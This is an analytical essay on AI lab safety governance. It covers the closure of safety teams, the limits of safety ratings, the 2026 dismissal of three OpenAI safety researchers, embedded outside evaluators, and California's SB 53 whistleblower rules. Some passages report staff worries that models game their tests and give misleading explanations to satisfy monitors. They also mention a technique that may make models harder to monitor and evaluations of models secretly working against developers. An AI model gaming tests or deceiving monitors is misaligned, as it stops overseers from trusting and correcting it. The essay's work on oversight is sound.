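Achiam's new job was to study how the world will change in response to AI, rather than to examine OpenAI. Axios reported in August 2026 that he had since left. His departure is weak evidence about the other members, but he was the only one whose new role OpenAI had made public.

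OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within 21 months. Bromley and Powell list "perpetual reform" among the consequences of means–ends decoupling. An organisation that can't tell whether a structure works has no good reason to stop changing it. OpenAI's record fits this account, but it also fits the company's own explanation, because a company that reorganises everything will also reorganise its safety teams. Comparing how long safety teams and product teams last at OpenAI would help decide between the two explanations.

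### Closures at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Former members of Ethics and Society said their job had been to show product teams how to apply those rules, because designers and engineers often couldn't see what the principles meant for a particular product.

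Microsoft answered that it had been adding people who work on responsible AI, both in the office and in product teams. In May 2023 it put the total at nearly 350, of whom 129 did this work full time. If these figures are right, far more people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft than were ever on the closed team. But about 220 of them also had other duties, and a headcount doesn't show what they do when those duties conflict with their responsible AI work.

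Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members were moving to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. According to Business Insider, layoffs earlier that year had already greatly reduced the team, so Meta had fewer people to reassign than the announcement suggested.

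The main difference is that Microsoft kept a central office responsible for the rules, while reports of Meta's change don't mention one. Evidence from diversity programmes suggests that Microsoft's arrangement is the more promising of the two. But Microsoft still lost the people who connected the rules to the products, so its most likely failure is a good policy that engineers don't know how to follow.

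### When closing a team spreads its work

All three companies said, in one form or another, that the work would continue elsewhere, and this can be true. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own firm. Of the six who replied, only one had. A separate team that product managers have never heard of doesn't protect anybody, and its members might achieve more by sitting with the engineers. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped that responsible-AI work would eventually be part of every stage of product development.

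But they wanted it to come with formal reviews and clear accountability. If Tarn moves eight safety specialists into eight product teams, each of them gets a manager whose goals are about launches. Suppose they spend 80% of their time on safety in the first year and 30% in the second. Safety work then falls from the equivalent of 6.4 full-time staff to 2.4, without anyone having decided to cut it.

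Some observations would help to distinguish a team whose work has spread from one whose work is fading away.

| Observation | The work has spread | The work is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Some still change or slip because of former members' objections | They change only after an outside scandal |
| Budget | The work has its own money and chips, at least as much as before | The money has gone into product budgets |
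| Owners | One named person answers for each danger | Several people share it alongside other duties |
| Timing | Former members see plans earlier than they used to | They see plans at the same stage or later |
| People | Most still do the work a year later | Most have moved to product work or left |

In the row on launches, a year without a delay fits both columns, because if former members now influence designs early, there may be nothing left to block at the end. A delay that does happen is still good evidence, and usually better than a budget. A lab can give a few per cent of its chips to safety research without postponing anything, but weeks lost on a release may let a competitor get ahead.

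Outsiders know very little of this. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for each of the subjects its Preparedness team used to cover, which partly fills in the row on owners. It has not said the same about Mission Alignment. Microsoft published headcounts, and Meta said only in general terms where its staff went. None of the three has published a list of launches that former members changed or delayed, though such a list would be the most convincing reply to their critics.

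### What safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading companies. For the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. None got better than a C+. The panel relied mainly on public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

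Any edition built on those sources will measure documents better than authority. Experts can read a framework and judge whether its thresholds are specific, but they can't see who won the argument the week before a launch. Suppose Tarn and a rival publish the same framework, and so deserve the same grade on documents alone. Tarn's head of safety asked for a delay four times last year and got it three times, while the rival's head of safety asked four times and never got it.

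A rating also gives companies a reason to publish more, and writing a policy is easier than carrying it out. Publishing still has some value, because California can now penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework. But a company's grade could rise for several years without its safety staff gaining any influence.

The index could ask companies how often safety staff requested a delay, how often they got one, and how long it lasted. Companies might refuse to answer, or encourage staff to make requests that are easy to grant. An outside assessor with access to the records would be harder to fool, because they could see what each request was about.

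The diversity study partly supports the use of ratings. Kalev and colleagues also recorded only whether a structure existed, and this was enough to separate the programmes that worked from those that didn't. So an index that gives more weight to a named owner than to a statement of principles may be measuring something useful. But Kalev and colleagues could check each structure against three decades of results, while nobody yet knows whether a lab with a better grade is less likely to cause a disaster.

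## Dissent, dismissal and outside assessors

Employees often learn that a safety structure doesn't work long before outsiders can. They can then complain, resign or keep quiet. Outsiders usually hear about the problem only if an employee complains publicly, resigns and explains why, or talks to an assessor the lab has let in.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

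Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they had to compete with lorries. He concluded that the competition had made things worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways could manage without their money because the state covered the losses.

Safety researchers can easily find other jobs, so the theory predicts that the most worried ones will leave first. Suppose ten evaluators at Tarn, the invented lab, rate their worry about a new model, and each gives a different whole number from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. If the three most worried leave, the average falls to 4, although nobody has changed their mind and the model is no safer.

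Being able to leave easily can also give employees more influence when they object, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. This works only for people the managers want to keep, so a safety team that executives find inconvenient gains nothing by threatening to leave.

Hirschman also noticed that people can leave some organizations and still be affected by what those organizations do. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates, and a researcher who quits a lab would still suffer from an AI disaster. People in this position may stay for a long time because they believe things would be worse without them. Hirschman's example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues treated some of them as official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences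 but made their objections predictable and easy to discount.

### How silence spreads

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked in *Organizational Silence* (2000) why so many employees who know about a problem don't tell their superiors. They put much of the blame on managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and create few ways for bad news to reach them. Employees then come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort.

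These beliefs spread when employees talk to each other. Someone who has never been punished can become afraid after hearing a colleague's story, and the shared belief may exaggerate the real danger. Morrison and Milliken proposed this as a theory and did not test it with their own data.

If they are right, good job offers elsewhere should make safety staff less afraid to speak up but no more hopeful that it will change anything. Staff would speak freely at first, stop when nothing changed, and then leave. But an accusation of mishandling secrets could bring the fear back, because rival labs have secrets too and may hesitate to hire the person accused.

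### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the work on safety cases. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

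Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that Financial Express reproduced.

OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three researchers say that they followed the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI had clear rules about confidential documents in general but not about working with outside investigators in an emergency.

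The three also deny a leak that OpenAI's note does not accuse them of. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique in Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the three had worked on keeping this possible. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get several labs to agree on limits, and that they therefore had no reason to leak it.

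Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In its note, OpenAI stressed that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", but this doesn't fully answer Korbak's complaint that he was dismissed over how he dealt with an outside assessor.

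Balesni's case also involved outsiders, as he was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

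**Email access.** Wang says OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI has not publicly disputed these details, but it referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter".

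OpenAI has not named the policies, documents or recipients involved in that breach, or said whether all three researchers did the same thing. The researchers mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. Their letter doesn't include the messages in which managers supposedly approved of their work. Keeping personnel matters private is normal and may protect the three as well as the company, but outsiders can't choose between the accounts without the dated policies and those messages. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material.

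The effect on remaining staff is the same whichever account is true. Wang warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". An employee who doesn't know what the three did can't be sure of avoiding it, so a vague explanation probably causes more fear than a detailed one. OpenAI wrote that it forgives mistakes made in good faith and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. That may reassure some people, but a written rule on what employees can tell outside assessors would be more useful. OpenAI could provide one, as requested in the letter, without discussing anyone's dismissal.

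### Gebru and Aschenbrenner

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 also began with a disagreement over what a researcher could share. Google wanted her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused them. Google refused and ended her employment immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she was fired, while Google considers her departure a resignation. Google's Jeff Dean said the paper had ignored relevant research and reached reviewers too late. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and in early 2021 Google promised new procedures for sensitive departures but did not reinstate her.

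OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive material. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi reports Aschenbrenner's claims that a team had gone through all his communications, and that the company objected to him telling a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. Zvi is sympathetic and concludes that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete. OpenAI says the concerns he raised, which included warnings to the board about security, did not lead to his dismissal.

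The 2026 dispute is closer to Aschenbrenner's than to Gebru's, since it too is about what employees could share with outside experts. In both cases, OpenAI might have used confidentiality rules against critics, as Wang suggests. But safety researchers consult outsiders more than most employees do, so they would face confidentiality disputes more often even at a company that wasn't targeting critics.

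### Petitions and unnamed sources

People who speak together run less risk than someone who speaks alone. Korbak and his co-authors report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which popularised "pacing", a term Wang coined for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. Morrison and Milliken's theory suggests that such a petition helps partly by letting employees who had kept their doubts to themselves see that hundreds of colleagues share them.

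The 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return had more force than the petition because nearly all the staff signed it and threatened to leave. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, so the petition's 394 signers are a much smaller share, and signing didn't commit them to quitting. In September 2026, Altman and other chief executives endorsed a slower pace. The petition may have influenced them, but so may the Hugging Face attack and the pressure from rivals and officials that followed it.

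In November, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the companies' unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah, more than two dozen sources described arguments over whether to keep future models internal and whether to train more advanced ones at all. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, and that some models give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

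Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the report, but the employees were arguing about other systems.

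Two dozen people can't show how common each view is among thousands of employees. Their accounts do suggest that staff at both labs argue about the most important decisions, which fits OpenAI's description of spirited daily debate. The sources wouldn't give their names, which may be because they feared retaliation or just because they were bound by ordinary confidentiality rules. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, which would require some of them to risk speaking by name.

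### Robinson's resignation and the effects of leaving

Two days after the first report of the dismissals, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI. He argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International. He thought new rules and legislation would not be enough without a change in culture and a new science of controlling autonomous AI.

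His essay can't have caused OpenAI's main acts of caution in September, because the company had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training its most capable models. In November, OpenAI tightened its requirements for moving models between stages, but other critics had been asking for changes too. With his departure, the company lost someone who knew its launches well and openly criticized how it ran them, and so far there is better evidence for that loss than for any effect on policy.

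Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. In a passage that Willison reposted, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that people who refused to sign it could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Hirschman thought that organisations sometimes make leaving expensive to discourage it, whereas this agreement made it expensive to leave and then criticise the company.

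After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a letter in which eleven current and former employees and two people from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. It also notes that the signatories gave few details. That is understandable in a letter about confidentiality, but it meant readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

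Whistleblowers also complained to the authorities that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and prevented them from warning officials. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*, OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures. The exit agreement was easy to correct because it was a specific document that embarrassed the company, and changing it didn't delay a product. Robinson's complaint about constant deadlines would be much harder to address.

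People who leave can also gain power elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit bill. Dario Amodei founded a competitor, Anthropic. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Altman pledged to match it. This is probably the best example of former employees changing OpenAI's policy, although they had left almost six years earlier.

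Hirschman's railway comparison only partly fits AI labs, because passengers who switched to lorries had no further effect on the railways, while researchers who leave a lab can write laws that govern it or compete with it. These options are slow and open to only a few people, and they have little effect on a model the lab plans to release next month.

### How outside evaluators got inside

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access to a lab's internal models, records or staff. Assessors don't depend on the lab for promotion when they report problems, and employees can bring them concerns that managers ignore. METR had much less access in its early work with labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, which did not amount to audits or meaningful oversight.

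The Hugging Face investigation went deeper but was rushed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators, two of them from METR, first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had much worse judgment than human researchers. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising a Reuters investigation, adds that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the attack and removed unpublished information, although researchers said the main conclusions had not changed.

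Altman pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Later negotiations were largely about who would control the evaluators' reports. Two unnamed people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control, and that one idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

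The labs' worries about secrecy are reasonable, because assessors may work with several competitors. Thieves may also target METR, which disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. But assessors often need the same information that competitors want. A description of how a lab trained a model, for example, could help a rival copy the model and help METR understand why it misbehaves.

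### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

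The exception for architecture could matter a great deal. Korbak and his colleagues worried about architectures that make a model's reasoning unreadable, and an assessor who can't see the architecture may have trouble detecting a switch to one. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after an internal check, when they are important enough. It also reports that the six assessors work separately from other METR staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

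Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only organisation at the top level.

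Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners from the regulator work inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't end their visit, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR takes no payment for this work, but it has accepted free access and tokens (computing credit for running models) from labs, according to its *Featured Research*. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

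### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an assessor's.

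| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether safeguards detect it | Quality of alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share as with a colleague, outside excluded categories | Pre-approved staff, others only after OpenAI is involved | Pre-approved researchers |
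| Publication | No veto, redactions in set categories | Two reports, redactions of confidential information | Nothing on internal-only models |

The limits on contact drew the strongest criticism. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee contacts Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

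The dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. NPR quoted Korbak calling the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that assessors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer. The blogger Zvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

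OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list, and that they have a process for getting formal statements about things they learn informally. If OpenAI refuses such a statement, Apollo can say so in its report. This gives the company a reason not to refuse too often, because readers would wonder what it was hiding.

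OpenAI's defence of the slow start is fair for a pilot, and the agreements let outsiders study things none had studied before. METR's part is narrower than METR had proposed, but OpenAI did not end their collaboration, which the dismissed researchers had feared it would. But an approved list is very different from employee-level access. A worried employee who isn't on the list must tell OpenAI before talking to Apollo in any depth. Few people would do that weeks after the company dismissed a colleague who says he lost his job for how he talked to METR. Anthropic's rule is better in this respect because it tells most employees in advance that they may talk.

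### Whistleblower protection in California

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

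The act also helps employees who suspect that their employer invented another reason for dismissing them. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023 and depended on what Ilya Sutskever collected from his colleagues.

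Before the act, protection depended mostly on general employment law and company policy. Of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Employees can learn from a published policy where to complain, but the employer still decides whether it has followed the policy.

SB 53 leaves out many people and concerns. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not count as a covered employee, though other California law protects workers who report illegal acts. Contractors may not be covered either. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Robinson's complaint about constant deadlines would be hard to present as a specific danger on that scale, as would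 many early warnings about weak tests.

The act would also do little to protect the conduct in dispute at OpenAI. An employee who tells METR about a danger doesn't get the protection that comes with telling the attorney general, because METR is not an authority, a manager or a colleague. The same is true of telling researchers at other labs, with whom Balesni was discussing commitments on monitoring. Reporting to the attorney general first wouldn't protect a later report to METR. California could extend the protection to reports made to embedded assessors, provided the assessors keep them confidential. Until it does, a lab could promise the same protection in its contracts with assessors and tell its staff about it.
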